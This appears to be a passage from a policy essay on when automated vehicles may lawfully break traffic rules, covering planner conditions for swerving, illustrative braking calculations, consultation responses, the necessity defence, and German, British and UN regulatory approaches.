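The ride comfort envelope lies outside both. As long as other road users stay beyond it, the vehicle can respond to whatever they do without braking or steering uncomfortably. A manufacturer can set this envelope to suit its brand and can define it by acceleration instead of distance.

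The vehicle may not break the traffic code just because another road user enters its duty-of-care envelope, if the two are not on course to collide. For example, if another car cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the vehicle may not cross a solid line to regain its distance. It must obey the code, keep clear of everyone else and restore the gap within a reasonable time, most likely by slowing down.

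When the planner does predict contact, it looks for a trajectory that meets the first of these descriptions, and moves down the list only if it finds none:

1. The vehicle misses the hazard, keeps its duty-of-care distance from everybody and obeys the code.
2. It misses the hazard and obeys the code, but passes the hazard more closely than the duty of care would normally allow.
3. It misses the hazard by breaking the code, and keeps its duty-of-care distance from everybody else.
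4. It brakes and steers as hard as it can to soften the collision, and still keeps its distance from everybody else.

A trajectory that breaks the code must also end with the vehicle either complying with the code again or in a minimal-risk condition, which is a safe stopped state. The planner computes trajectories only about ten seconds ahead, so without this requirement it could select a swerve that is safe for those ten seconds but leaves the vehicle in the path of a lorry just afterwards.

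If the vehicle can no longer detect its surroundings partway through, the planner has to assume that the hazard is still there and follow the same requirements as closely as it can.

### A pedestrian at 20 metres and at 12

The figures in this example are an illustration and do not describe a real vehicle. A vehicle drives at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, on a dry two-lane road with a solid centre line. It takes 0.2 seconds to react, in which it covers 2.8 metres, and then brakes at 8 m/s². The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

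13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 12.1 metres

The vehicle therefore stops in about 15 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, it can stop with about five metres to spare. It therefore may not cross the line, even if the other lane is empty and swerving would be gentler on the passengers.

If the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, only 9.2 metres remain for braking after the vehicle has reacted. Its speed on reaching the pedestrian would be:

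√(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 9.2) ≈ 6.7 m/s, or about 24 km/h

The planner next checks whether the vehicle can steer around the pedestrian inside its own lane. If it can't, the vehicle may cross the line, but only if its sensors show that the other lane is clear for the whole manoeuvre. Otherwise it brakes in its lane and hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h.

The swerve also has to be physically possible. Without braking, the vehicle reaches the pedestrian about two-thirds of a second after it has reacted. If it swerves with a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s², it moves about 1.5 metres aside in that time, which may be enough to miss a pedestrian at the edge of its path but probably not one in the middle. If the pedestrian appeared 10 metres ahead, it would move less than a metre. In this example, the licence therefore matters mainly for pedestrians who appear between about 10 and 15 metres ahead, because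 the vehicle can stop for those farther away and can hardly move aside before hitting those who are closer.

A planner built on ranked rules produced much the same behaviour in simulation. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the top rule forbids collisions, the next rules discourage crossing lane lines, and speed rules come lower. The vehicle approaches a stationary car in its lane. If it is going too fast to stop and the next lane has a gap, it changes lanes. If another car fills the gap, changing lanes would only cause a different collision. If the vehicle is slow enough to stop, it stops, because the minimum-speed rule ranks below the rules against crossing lane lines. If the stationary car leaves enough room, the vehicle goes around it without leaving the lane.

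### Speeding and mounting the pavement

Crossing a solid line is an easy case, because it hurts nobody if the other lane is empty. Reed and colleagues chose two breaches that carry risks themselves, exceeding the speed limit and mounting the pavement. They read the published responses to the British consultation and informally asked experts they knew. The Scottish Law Commission ran the consultation jointly with the Law Commission of England and Wales. In 2019 it published counts of the responses, along with a poll of motorists submitted by the RAC, a motoring organisation.

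| What the vehicle might do, and why | Who answered | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 consultation respondents | 56% |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | The same 124 | 52% |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic moving | The same 124 | 37% |
| Speed slightly in the interests of safety | 2,201 motorists | 85% |
| Speed slightly to avoid braking sharply at a lower limit | The same 2,201 | 75% |
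| Speed slightly to keep traffic moving | The same 2,201 | 68% |

More respondents would let a vehicle mount the pavement to make way for an ambulance (56%) than to avoid a crash (52%). The four conditions, by contrast, permit it only when a collision is imminent. The difference in support is small, but the respondents' reasons explain it. A vehicle swerving to avoid a crash reaches the pavement at speed, whereas one making way for an ambulance can creep over the kerb. The Confederation of Passenger Transport suggested a limit of about 5 km/h for making way.

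Transport Systems Catapult, a British transport research body, wanted to forbid such swerves because the vehicle's sensors may not cover enough of the pavement, people can come out of buildings and gardens, and the bump of the kerb may make the vehicle hard to control. It also expected that swerving would extremely rarely be the best option on roads with a 30 mph limit, which fits the five-metre band in the example above. In a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people, or 80% of those who answered, said that an automated vehicle should never mount the pavement. The sample is tiny, but one respondent made the serious point that children and elderly or disabled people might not get out of the way in time.

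Volvo suggested that developers include the pavement in a vehicle's operational design domain only if the vehicle can handle the conflicts it might meet there. Applied to the four conditions, this means that a vehicle whose sensors cannot reliably detect people on a pavement should stay off it, because the vehicle can never establish that the pavement is clear.

Of 123 respondents, around 60 thought an automated vehicle should never exceed the speed limit, and a similar number thought it might sometimes need to. Nobody wanted it to go much faster than the limit. The RAC poll found far more support for exceeding the limit, but its respondents were motorists, who gain from speeding in a way that pedestrians do not. It also covered only speeds within the police tolerance, which was 10% plus 2 mph above the limit under the guidelines in force at the time. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for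 Transport Safety (PACTS) objected that the tolerance exists because measuring equipment is imprecise and the police concentrate on serious offences, so it does not give anyone permission to speed.

The most concrete case for speeding came from the company Amey. A vehicle on a two-lane motorway is overtaking a lorry travelling at 56 mph, and a broken-down lorry is blocking the overtaking lane ahead. The vehicle may need to speed up to get past the moving lorry and pull in. A rough calculation, again only as an illustration, makes this case less convincing. Suppose the vehicle is driving at the 70 mph limit and must gain another 25 metres on the moving lorry before it can pull in. Even if it could jump instantly to 79 mph, the top of the police tolerance, it would use 86 metres of road. With the reaction time and brakes of the earlier example, it could stop in 68 metres. Because it can brake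 lawfully, it has no justification for speeding, unless somebody is following so closely that braking would cause a crash. Otherwise, speeding is necessary only if the vehicle has nearly finished overtaking and the obstruction is too close for it to stop.

Reed and colleagues also polled the audience at a European conference in 2021, and everyone agreed that automated driving should put safety above comfort and travel time. This agreement settles little, because in the consultation, respondents on both sides of the speeding question said they were defending safety.

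### Emergencies, ambulances and convenience

D'Amato and colleagues treat a situation as an emergency when the planner predicts contact. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) instead treats traffic rules as a means to road safety, so pursuing safety may sometimes require breaking one. It was written by an expert group advising the European Commission, three of whom, including Reed, later worked on the study of speeding and pavements. When a rule conflicts with safety, the group suggests that legislators could change it, the vehicle could hand control to a person who decides whether to break it, or the vehicle could break it and provide an explanation afterwards, leaving the courts to judge. The group does not accept comfort or efficiency as a justification for breaking a rule.

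So far this is close to D'Amato and colleagues, but the expert group's own example of a breach that may be acceptable is mounting a kerb to let an emergency vehicle through, when no collision is imminent. If an explicit rule protected the pavement, a vehicle following the four conditions would have to stay on the road and block the ambulance. The patient is in danger, but not from this vehicle. The conditions are too narrow here, and most respondents who answered the pavement question would probably agree.

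A written exception could fix this without loosening the conditions for other breaches. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that stores each traffic rule with layers of exceptions. For example, the base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and a layer above it permits crossing with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. Because the exception is explicit, the software can also check whether a particular breach was justified. An exception for ambulances would fit the same format and could include a speed limit for driving onto the kerb.

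Handing the decision to a person could also work for an ambulance, because the vehicle may hear or see it from some way off. The Metropolitan Police told the consultation that a vehicle should always obey the law, and that the "user-in-charge", a person who can take over the driving, should decide whether to depart from it. Handing over cannot work for the pedestrian, because the person would have too little time to react. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers had two seconds to react to a sudden failure just before a curve, and none of them kept the car on the road. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 12 metres in less than one second.

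Some breaches for convenience are unnecessary. Three-quarters of the motorists in the RAC poll would let a vehicle speed briefly to avoid braking sharply when the limit drops. But as one respondent pointed out, a vehicle with a good map can anticipate the sign. It can slow from 60 to 30 mph at a gentle 1.5 m/s² if it starts about 180 metres before the sign. It would still have to brake late for a temporary limit that is missing from its map.

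Traffic flow can be a matter of safety as well as convenience, because slow vehicles can create danger. Transport Canada told the consultation that differences in speed between vehicles can be a significant factor in collisions. Zurich Insurance thought that vehicles unable to keep up would frustrate other drivers, and cited the A9 road, where safety improved after the speed limit for heavy goods vehicles rose from 40 to 50 mph. The A9 is a good argument for raising a limit that is too low, but it does not show that lorry drivers should have chosen their own speeds while the limit was still 40 mph.

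### How wide the licence should be

Reed and colleagues would let vehicles break traffic rules in more cases than the four conditions allow, because strict obedience may not minimise risk. Their goal function could reduce risk in the case of the van from the introduction, parked half in the lane beside a solid line. The planner predicts that the driver unloading the van will stay in place and that there will be no collision, so an explicit ban on crossing the line still applies. If passing inside the lane would bring the driver within the duty-of-care envelope, the vehicle has to wait. Waiting is safe for the person unloading, but drivers behind may lose patience and pull out around both vehicles with a poor view of oncoming traffic. A comparison of risks might well favour crossing the line straight away while the other lane is empty.

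Their doubt that anyone can define emergencies in advance is a weaker objection to D'Amato and colleagues than it seems. The four conditions need no list of emergencies, because they apply in the same way to a deer, a falling mattress or a child once the planner predicts contact. A vehicle that compares risks, by contrast, must estimate the risk of each option, and those estimates will be least reliable in the unusual situations where permission to break a rule is supposed to help.

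Reed and colleagues themselves set out the main safety argument for a narrow licence, which is predictability. Other road users need to anticipate what a vehicle will do. If they expect automated vehicles always to stop at red lights, driving on might even count as driving without reasonable consideration. Reed and colleagues cite a study in which Noah Goodall found that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. He thought that where and when they stopped at intersections had probably contributed.

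This finding supports predictable driving, but not necessarily obedience to the law. A vehicle that stops fully where most drivers roll through obeys the law but may surprise the driver behind. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* mentions "roadmanship", an informal standard under which a vehicle should be as easy to anticipate as a competent and careful human driver. By that standard, going around the van may be what everybody expects. The objection is more serious for a vehicle that decides case by case whether to break a rule, because its decision could depend on details that nobody outside the vehicle can see.

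A vehicle can also be too predictable. Charles Fox, who applies game theory to encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles, told the consultation that people would learn to exploit a vehicle that always gave way, until it made no progress at all. Permission to swerve might give them another way to do this, since anyone who knew the conditions could make a vehicle cross the line by stepping off the kerb at the right moment.

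The other argument for a narrow licence to break traffic rules is that it keeps legislators in control of how vehicles drive. If a city lowers a limit from 30 to 20 mph, a fleet that obeys the limit slows by 10 mph on the first day, while a fleet that matches surrounding traffic slows only as much as human drivers do. Transport Systems Catapult expected even a small tolerance to become the new limit, because manufacturers would compete to make their vehicles attractive.

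In routine driving, the argument for keeping regulators in control seems stronger than the argument for giving vehicles broad permission to break traffic rules, because waiting for a regulator to correct a bad rule mostly causes delay and some risky overtaking. But there is no time to consult a regulator about a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, so even a narrow permission has to cover that case.

### How the conditions fail

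All four conditions depend on the planner's estimate of what is on the road, which can be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a pedestrian steps out within the five-metre band once every ten million kilometres, and that the software detects a pedestrian who is not there once every million. Ten of every eleven swerves would then be unnecessary. Most would do no damage, because the vehicle swerves only into a lane it has classified as clear, but that classification relies on the same sensors that produced the false detection. A wider buffer in the collision envelope would cause more unnecessary swerves, because more near misses would count as predicted contact.

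Developers could make the vehicle wait until it was surer, but at 50 km/h another 0.3 seconds of checking uses up four of the five metres in which a swerve would have been both permitted and useful. The vehicle can start braking while it checks, and in many cases the sensible compromise will be to brake first and swerve only on better evidence.

The vehicle can also misjudge the road surface. On a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 22 metres to stop from 50 km/h. It may therefore cross the line to avoid a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, which it could not do on a dry road. If the software still uses the dry-road figure for grip, the vehicle will brake in its lane and hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. If it uses the wet-road figure on a dry road, the vehicle will cross the line unnecessarily.

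The decision to swerve is harder when the vehicle cannot see the whole oncoming lane. Suppose the vehicle needs three seconds to leave its lane and return. If it and an oncoming car both travel at 50 km/h, each covers about 42 metres in that time, so the vehicle needs to see at least about 84 metres of clear road. If a bend limits its view to 60 metres, it cannot rule out an oncoming car within that distance. D'Amato and colleagues say that moving into an occluded area can count as negligent, because the vehicle cannot reasonably determine what harm it might cause.

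That rule is defensible, but it can lead to a bad outcome. If the chance of a car in the hidden stretch is one in a hundred, the vehicle would almost certainly hit the pedestrian to spare other people a 1% risk of a head-on crash. Reed and colleagues' formula would probably send the vehicle across the line, provided it had a sound estimate of that risk. It might have one on a quiet country road at night. On an unfamiliar road the estimate would be a guess, and a bad guess would endanger the people in the oncoming car.

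Setting the duty-of-care envelope too wide has a similar effect. If a swerve would miss the pedestrian and pass an oncoming cyclist at 1.5 metres, a one-metre envelope allows it, but a two-metre envelope forbids it, and the vehicle hits the pedestrian to give the cyclist room. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious envelope can rule out options in this way. They consider the RSS following distance much longer than the legal duty of care requires, because Mobileye designed it to guarantee that no collision occurs. But even RSS does not assume the worst of all road users. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, notes that driving would be impossible if drivers had to allow for the most extreme behaviour of others. Whoever sets the envelope therefore has to decide how much bad behaviour to plan for, which cannot be determined by measuring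 brakes or sensors.

The vehicle may also have caused the emergency. PACTS rejected the argument for speeding out of danger partly because developers should program vehicles to avoid such situations. A vehicle already in an emergency should still swerve, as in the case of the child who runs out between parked cars.

However, the four conditions alone give the most freedom to vehicles that approach too fast. At 50 km/h on a dry road, a vehicle may not cross the line to avoid a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, because it can stop in time. At 60 km/h it needs almost 21 metres to stop, so it may cross. At 30 km/h it stops in six metres and hardly ever needs to cross. The conditions therefore need a separate limit on how fast the vehicle may approach places where people could step out. RSS has a rule of this kind, which requires vehicles to be careful where visibility is limited. The duty of care to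 every road user, which D'Amato and colleagues rank as the highest principle, should have the same effect.

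## Checking those conditions against the law in force

The four conditions for breaking a traffic rule come from an American legal defence, and D'Amato and colleagues claim that developers can apply them without new laws. They may well be right about the pedestrian in the road. But a driver who pleads necessity is justifying a split-second decision afterwards, whereas a manufacturer programs the decision long before the situation arises. German and British law also treat the problem quite differently.

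### Where American traffic law already ranks its rules

Each American state has its own traffic code, but all of them adapt a national model, the Uniform Vehicle Code. Most of the model code lists rules without ranking them, but a few clauses put one rule above another. For example, it bans stopping in an intersection or on a crosswalk, except "when necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic". Avoiding conflict with other traffic therefore outranks keeping the intersection clear, and a programmer can copy that order directly.

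The clause on pedestrians goes further, requiring every driver to take due care to avoid hitting a pedestrian or anyone on a human-powered vehicle "notwithstanding other provisions of this chapter". The rule about staying in a lane is in the same chapter, so a driver who crosses a line to miss a pedestrian could argue that the code ranks the pedestrian's safety above the lane rule. The argument is not conclusive, because the clause requires care but does not explicitly allow drivers to break another rule.

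In other rules, a single word creates the exception. The model code requires drivers to stay in one lane "as nearly as practicable", and Texas law uses almost the same phrase. The court in *Leming v. Texas* based its ruling on the fallen branch and the stray cyclist on that wording. D'Amato and colleagues think the same reasoning obviously covers pedestrians and other fallen objects. That seems likely, although the court named only those two hazards.

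In California, staying in the lane to obey a lane marking could breach the duty of care. The state's standard jury instructions cite *Guyton v. City of Los Angeles*, a 1959 decision under which ordinary care includes swerving as well as braking, if swerving would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision.

Courts do not always read the code so generously. A Florida court held that police could pull a driver over for stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb. An absolute speed limit has no flexible wording for a court to interpret. Appeal decisions also give limited guidance, because they bind courts only in their own state and few traffic offences reach an appeal court. A developer will often find no decision on the manoeuvre in question.

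### Florida's six conditions

If a traffic rule has no exception, a driver who breaks it has to rely on the defence of necessity. In *People v. Morris*, a 1987 California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, Judge Yegan wrote that nobody could reasonably expect a citizen to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The danger in that case was an injury, so the defence is wider in this respect than the four conditions, which apply only when a collision is imminent. A driverless taxi that followed them would keep to the speed limit with a bleeding passenger on board, although a court might excuse a human driver for speeding.

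Florida gives its juries a standard list of what the defence requires:

1. The defendant reasonably believed that there was a danger or emergency, and had not intentionally caused it.
2. It threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else.
3. The threat was real, imminent and impending.
4. The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by committing the offence.
5. The defendant committed the offence out of necessity, to avoid the danger.
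6. The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused.

A human driver who crosses a solid line into an empty lane to avoid a pedestrian 12 metres ahead should easily meet the four conditions. If the pedestrian were 20 metres ahead, the driver of the car in the earlier example would fail the fourth condition, because braking would have been enough. So far, the list leads to the same results as the four conditions.

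D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, so their vehicle could cross the line to avoid scraping another car's bumper, but Florida's defence requires a threat of significant harm to a person. A manufacturer that wanted to stay within that defence would have to narrow the condition, at least for traffic rules that lack a flexible word like "practicable".

On the other hand, Florida's law may be less strict about who created the danger, because its wording excludes only a danger that the defendant caused intentionally. In the case of the speeding vehicle that has to swerve around a child between parked cars, the speeding was careless, but nobody intended the emergency. The defence might still fail in a state with stricter wording.

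### Can a programmed breach be necessary?

D'Amato and colleagues conclude that a developer may legally program a vehicle to break the traffic code when their conditions hold. But *Morris* and *Leming* were about human drivers. An engineer writes the rule about swerving before anyone is in danger, so the threat at that point is neither imminent nor impending.

Planning to break a rule only if an emergency occurs should not, by itself, defeat the defence. The offence is crossing the line, not writing the software, and by the time the vehicle crosses the line there is a pedestrian in front of it. Driving instructors also teach pupils what to do if a child runs out, and a pupil who later swerves around a child faces just as real an emergency as a driver who never had the lesson.

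Planning makes it harder to show that there was no reasonable alternative. A surprised driver can brake or swerve, but a manufacturer could also have limited the vehicle's speed beside parked cars, fitted better sensors or kept the vehicle off that street. A prosecutor could argue that any of these would have avoided the emergency, and the trial would then be about the vehicle's design as much as the swerve. D'Amato and colleagues accept a version of this when they write that courts should judge programming decisions by the standard of reasonableness that applies to people. A manufacturer that had set a sensible approach speed would be in a much better position than one that had relied on permission to swerve.

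The condition about reasonable belief is also hard to apply, because a jury cannot ask a vehicle what it believed. If a driver honestly mistakes a shadow for a child, the jury considers whether that mistake was reasonable. With software, the jury would probably have to consider whether it was reasonable for the manufacturer to release a detector that makes such mistakes at a known rate. In the previous section's illustration, ten out of eleven swerves were for pedestrians who did not exist. A prosecutor could obtain that figure from the company's own tests.

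Even a successful plea does not permit the offence in advance. The defendant admits it, and a judge or jury then decides whether to excuse it. A manufacturer that programs a vehicle to break a traffic law is therefore predicting that a court will excuse the breach. A court seems fairly likely to excuse a swerve into an empty lane, but much less likely to excuse mounting a pavement, where harm is harder to rule out.

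### Notices to the company in California

A criminal defence also needs a defendant, and a driverless vehicle has no driver to charge. In California, police instead send the manufacturer the notice of noncompliance described earlier, which can lead the Department of Motor Vehicles to revoke the manufacturer's permit.

Unlike a jury, a department with that power needs to know whether the vehicle would do the same thing again, and whether it should. For a swerve around a pedestrian, the manufacturer can answer yes to both and produce the written conditions that the vehicle followed. A planner that weighs traffic law against progress, as Gerdes and Thornton suggested, would be harder to defend, because the company could receive another notice each time the vehicle broke the law to pass a double-parked van, and it would have no intention of correcting that behaviour.

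### Germany's rule for continuing a journey

Germany put its answer into law in 2021, in an Act that added sections to the Road Traffic Act. The government's bill and its reasons are in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), and the transport committee's changes are in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021).

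Section 1e(2) lists what the vehicle's equipment must be able to do. Under number 3, a vehicle that could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal-risk condition. The committee left that requirement unchanged. In the definition that became law, quoted in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022), the vehicle comes to a standstill in the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights, to keep its occupants and everybody else as safe as possible. The government's original definition mentioned other road users and third parties but not the occupants.

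The vehicle does not have to stay there. The procedure for continuing has three steps:

1. The vehicle proposes one or more manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, a person who is usually somewhere else, and sends data about the scene.
2. The supervisor assesses the proposal. If the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety, the supervisor must release it.
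3. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre by itself.

The committee added the condition about road safety and the explicit duty to assess the proposal. Supervisors can also suggest a manoeuvre in some situations, but under number 5 the vehicle must check it and refuse if it would endanger anybody. The Act therefore ranks people's safety first, above the supervisor's instructions. The supervisor's decision can override a traffic rule as it normally applies, and the traffic rule takes priority over continuing the journey.

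In the government's reasons, a supervisor may, for example, let a vehicle use the oncoming lane to get around a crashed car, drive through a traffic light stuck on red, or continue slowly to the next lay-by so that passengers can get out. The government describes these manoeuvres as ones that would break a rule in the abstract but are permissible in the specific situation. On that description, the supervisor decides whether the law, properly understood, allows the manoeuvre, and does not exempt the vehicle from the law. D'Amato and colleagues leave similar judgements to the software when a law is ambiguous, although they also let a developer bring in a person.

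With the pedestrian 12 metres ahead, the vehicle has no time for this procedure, which the government did not intend for such cases. The government explained that the vehicle must itself handle sudden problems that need an immediate solution. Number 3 is about continuing a journey, so it does not obviously apply to an emergency swerve. Number 2 requires the vehicle to follow traffic rules and to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. When the vehicle cannot avoid damaging one of several legally protected interests, that system must give human life the highest priority.

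That priority puts a person above a parked car or a dog. It does not expressly put a person above a solid line, because a lane marking is a rule and not an interest that a car can damage. Still, a system that let a pedestrian die rather than cross a line would hardly be designed to reduce harm. Section 1g also requires the keeper to store data when the vehicle swerves or changes lanes unplanned, so the legislators evidently expected vehicles to do both. German law therefore probably allows a vehicle to cross the line, but a manufacturer has to infer this from several clauses.

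The table compares the Act with a planner that decides everything inside the vehicle under the four conditions.

| Situation | Four conditions, applied by the vehicle | German Act |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is too close to brake for, and the next lane is clear | The vehicle crosses the solid line | The vehicle decides by itself and probably may cross |
| A crashed car blocks the lane beside a solid line | The vehicle waits, unless the rule has an exception for obstructions | The vehicle stops and asks, and the supervisor can let it pass |
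| A traffic light is stuck on red | The vehicle waits, unless the code covers faulty lights | The vehicle stops and asks, and the supervisor can let it go |
| A passenger is badly injured on an empty road | The vehicle keeps to the speed limit | The vehicle keeps to the speed limit, because it can continue lawfully |

In the second and third cases, the German vehicle gets moving again and the other one may not. The four conditions do not cover everyday obstructions unless a rule contains a flexible word, but the German supervisor can deal with all of them. An ethical tier could deal with them inside the vehicle if it ranked progress above some traffic rules, but number 3 does not let a German vehicle make that decision alone. Gerdes and Thornton's car, which crosses the line as soon as its cost function favours crossing, would need a supervisor in Germany unless the manoeuvre was already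 lawful.

Involving a person has drawbacks. The vehicle needs a stable radio link and must go into a minimal-risk condition if it loses the link. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that this requirement rules out wide use in remote areas, and regard the Act as a proof of concept that legislators will later revise. One supervisor may also look after several vehicles, and remote staff make mistakes, as when a Waymo vehicle in Austin received wrong advice about a school bus. The government created the role for a practical reason, but also because it believed that international road traffic conventions required a responsible person who could switch the automated system off.

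If a driverless shuttle stops behind the half-parked van while its supervisor looks at the data, the shuttle itself blocks the street until the supervisor answers. The government's reasons require the supervisor to make sure that a vehicle in a minimal-risk condition does not obstruct traffic. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, objects to a requirement to remove such a vehicle from the road without delay. It calls for an interpretation that works in practice and matches the rules for conventional vehicles. Bitkom has an obvious interest in lighter duties for operators, but the complaint is reasonable, since drivers of ordinary cars cannot always clear a breakdown at once either.

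### Recommendation 4 of the European expert group

The European Commission's expert group had considered this kind of procedure a year earlier. Recommendation 4 of its 2020 report, by Bonnefon and colleagues, calls for a review of traffic rules to make automated vehicles safer, and for research into when these vehicles might be justified in breaking a rule. It offers the three options described in the previous section: changing the rule, leaving the decision to a person, or breaking the rule and explaining the breach afterwards.

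Germany chose the second option, a supervisor, for blocked roads. The necessity defence is a version of the third, a later explanation, and D'Amato and colleagues prefer the first, a rule change, wherever no collision threatens. The recommendation is not binding, and a vehicle that broke a rule by following it would still be subject to national law. It is mainly useful for showing that one country can combine the options. A rule change suits a conflict that recurs every day, and a supervisor suits one that can wait a few minutes. When a pedestrian has just stepped out, the decision can only be explained afterwards.

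### "Safely" and "legally" in Great Britain

British law concentrates on the vehicle's overall record. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "safely" if it meets "an acceptably safe standard". It travels "legally" if it does so "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can do both.

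The second definition does not demand perfect obedience, so a vehicle could sometimes put an ethical rule above traffic law and still meet it. In the previous section's illustration, the vehicle encounters one real pedestrian and ten false detections in ten million kilometres. If it crossed a solid line every time, it would do so only eleven times, and a regulator might well call that risk acceptably low. A justified swerve arguably should not count as an infraction at all. A vehicle that covers 200 kilometres a day and illegally crosses a line once a day to pass a parked van would commit 50,000 infractions over the same distance. The Act gives no figure for what is acceptable, but the test would be much harder to pass for a planner that routinely breaks the law to make progress than for one that breaks rules only in emergencies.

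Section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also protects the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, who generally commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives itself, subject to exceptions in section 48. That person would not normally need to plead necessity for a swerve, and whether the vehicle acted properly would be a matter for the company and its regulator.

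When deciding what is safe enough, the Secretary of State must pay particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. A public draft of the statement appeared only in 2026. Lightwood (2026) announced the consultation to Parliament on June 17 in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft contains ten principles, and the consultation was due to close on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) explains that Section 1 did not come into force when the Act received Royal Assent in May 2024, and that the government expects to have the full framework in place by late 2027.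 A manufacturer designing a tiered system for Britain in October 2026 therefore knows the outline of the safety test but not its details.

The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes a standard equivalent to careful and competent drivers and no higher. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported that standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The government argues that the standard is already higher than average driving, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that nobody has defined a measurable standard above it.

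The paper describes such a driver through behaviour that examiners can test. It identifies five themes in the evidence: vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. The list does not set priorities for when two themes conflict. In the pedestrian case, reacting to the hazard means crossing the line, which breaks the traffic rules. The comparison with a human driver settles this case well enough, because any careful and competent driver would cross into an empty lane to save a life.

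The "careful and competent" standard is less help with the van. Many careful drivers would edge over a solid line to pass it, but respondents to the government's call for evidence thought that careful and competent driving meant obeying all traffic laws, including the Highway Code. In six workshops that the Department for Transport commissioned, members of the public often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. Vehicle examiners will have to define it more precisely. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, is considering defining a careful and competent driver, in its assessment of automated lane-keeping systems, as someone who drives well enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Such a driver would presumably wait behind the van, or at least know exactly which exception allows them to pass.

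Respondents also suggested that automated vehicles should make decisions in a transparent, risk-based way. The government's draft principles specific to automated vehicles cover staying within the limits of the authorisation and designing for the territory where the vehicle operates, but not transparency about decisions. Other parts of the framework may cover it. If they do not, a manufacturer could obtain authorisation without telling the public when its vehicles will break a rule.

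### Type approval in Europe and at the United Nations

Type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it, involves a similar comparison. When Germany drafted its Act, EU type-approval law was still written on the assumption that every vehicle had a driver. The government therefore created an approval valid only in Germany and promised to adjust it once adequate European rules existed.

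The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has since developed a regulation on automated driving systems. According to *Automated vehicles*, its general requirement is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it is expected to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it. The British government rejected a higher standard partly because it wanted to align with the regulation. Like the British draft, the requirement is too general to specify when a vehicle may break a traffic rule.

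The regulation would, however, let manufacturers make their case before a crash. They would have to submit a structured safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and then monitor its performance on the road. A company could include its conditions for crossing a solid line, the approach speeds that make such crossings rare, and test results showing how often the vehicle swerves unnecessarily. The approval authority could then reject the conditions or ask for narrower ones before the vehicle went on the road.

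## Ranking harms when every option hurts someone

An approval authority reading such a safety case would probably soon ask what the vehicle does when the next lane is not clear. Every trajectory then puts somebody at risk, so the vehicle can't choose one using only the rule "avoid harm", and the ethical tier also needs to rank harms.

An example with invented figures shows where the proposed rankings differ. An empty delivery vehicle is driving at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. If it brakes in its lane, it hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h, as in the earlier calculation. It could instead swerve across the centre line, where a car carrying only its driver is approaching. Harm is scored from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible harm, and risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause.

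| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Oncoming driver |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Certain collision, harm 0.2, risk 0.2 | No risk |
| Swerve | No risk | 25% chance of collision, harm 0.4, risk 0.1 |

Swerving halves the total risk but moves it from a pedestrian who stepped into the road to a driver who was in no danger.

### Leaving the danger where it is

D'Amato and colleagues forbid breaching the duty of care to one person in order to help another, so the delivery vehicle brakes but still hits the pedestrian. The planner never compares 0.2 with 0.1, because it discards any swerve that would bring the oncoming car inside the duty-of-care envelope.

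They argue that this contains the crash because it involves nobody new. Engineers also don't have to weigh one person's worth against another's, which may help people trust the vehicles. A vehicle that minimised overall harm could also have perverse effects. They cite the philosopher Patrick Lin, who pointed out that such a vehicle might aim for a cyclist with a helmet because a cyclist without one is more likely to die. They admit that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome.

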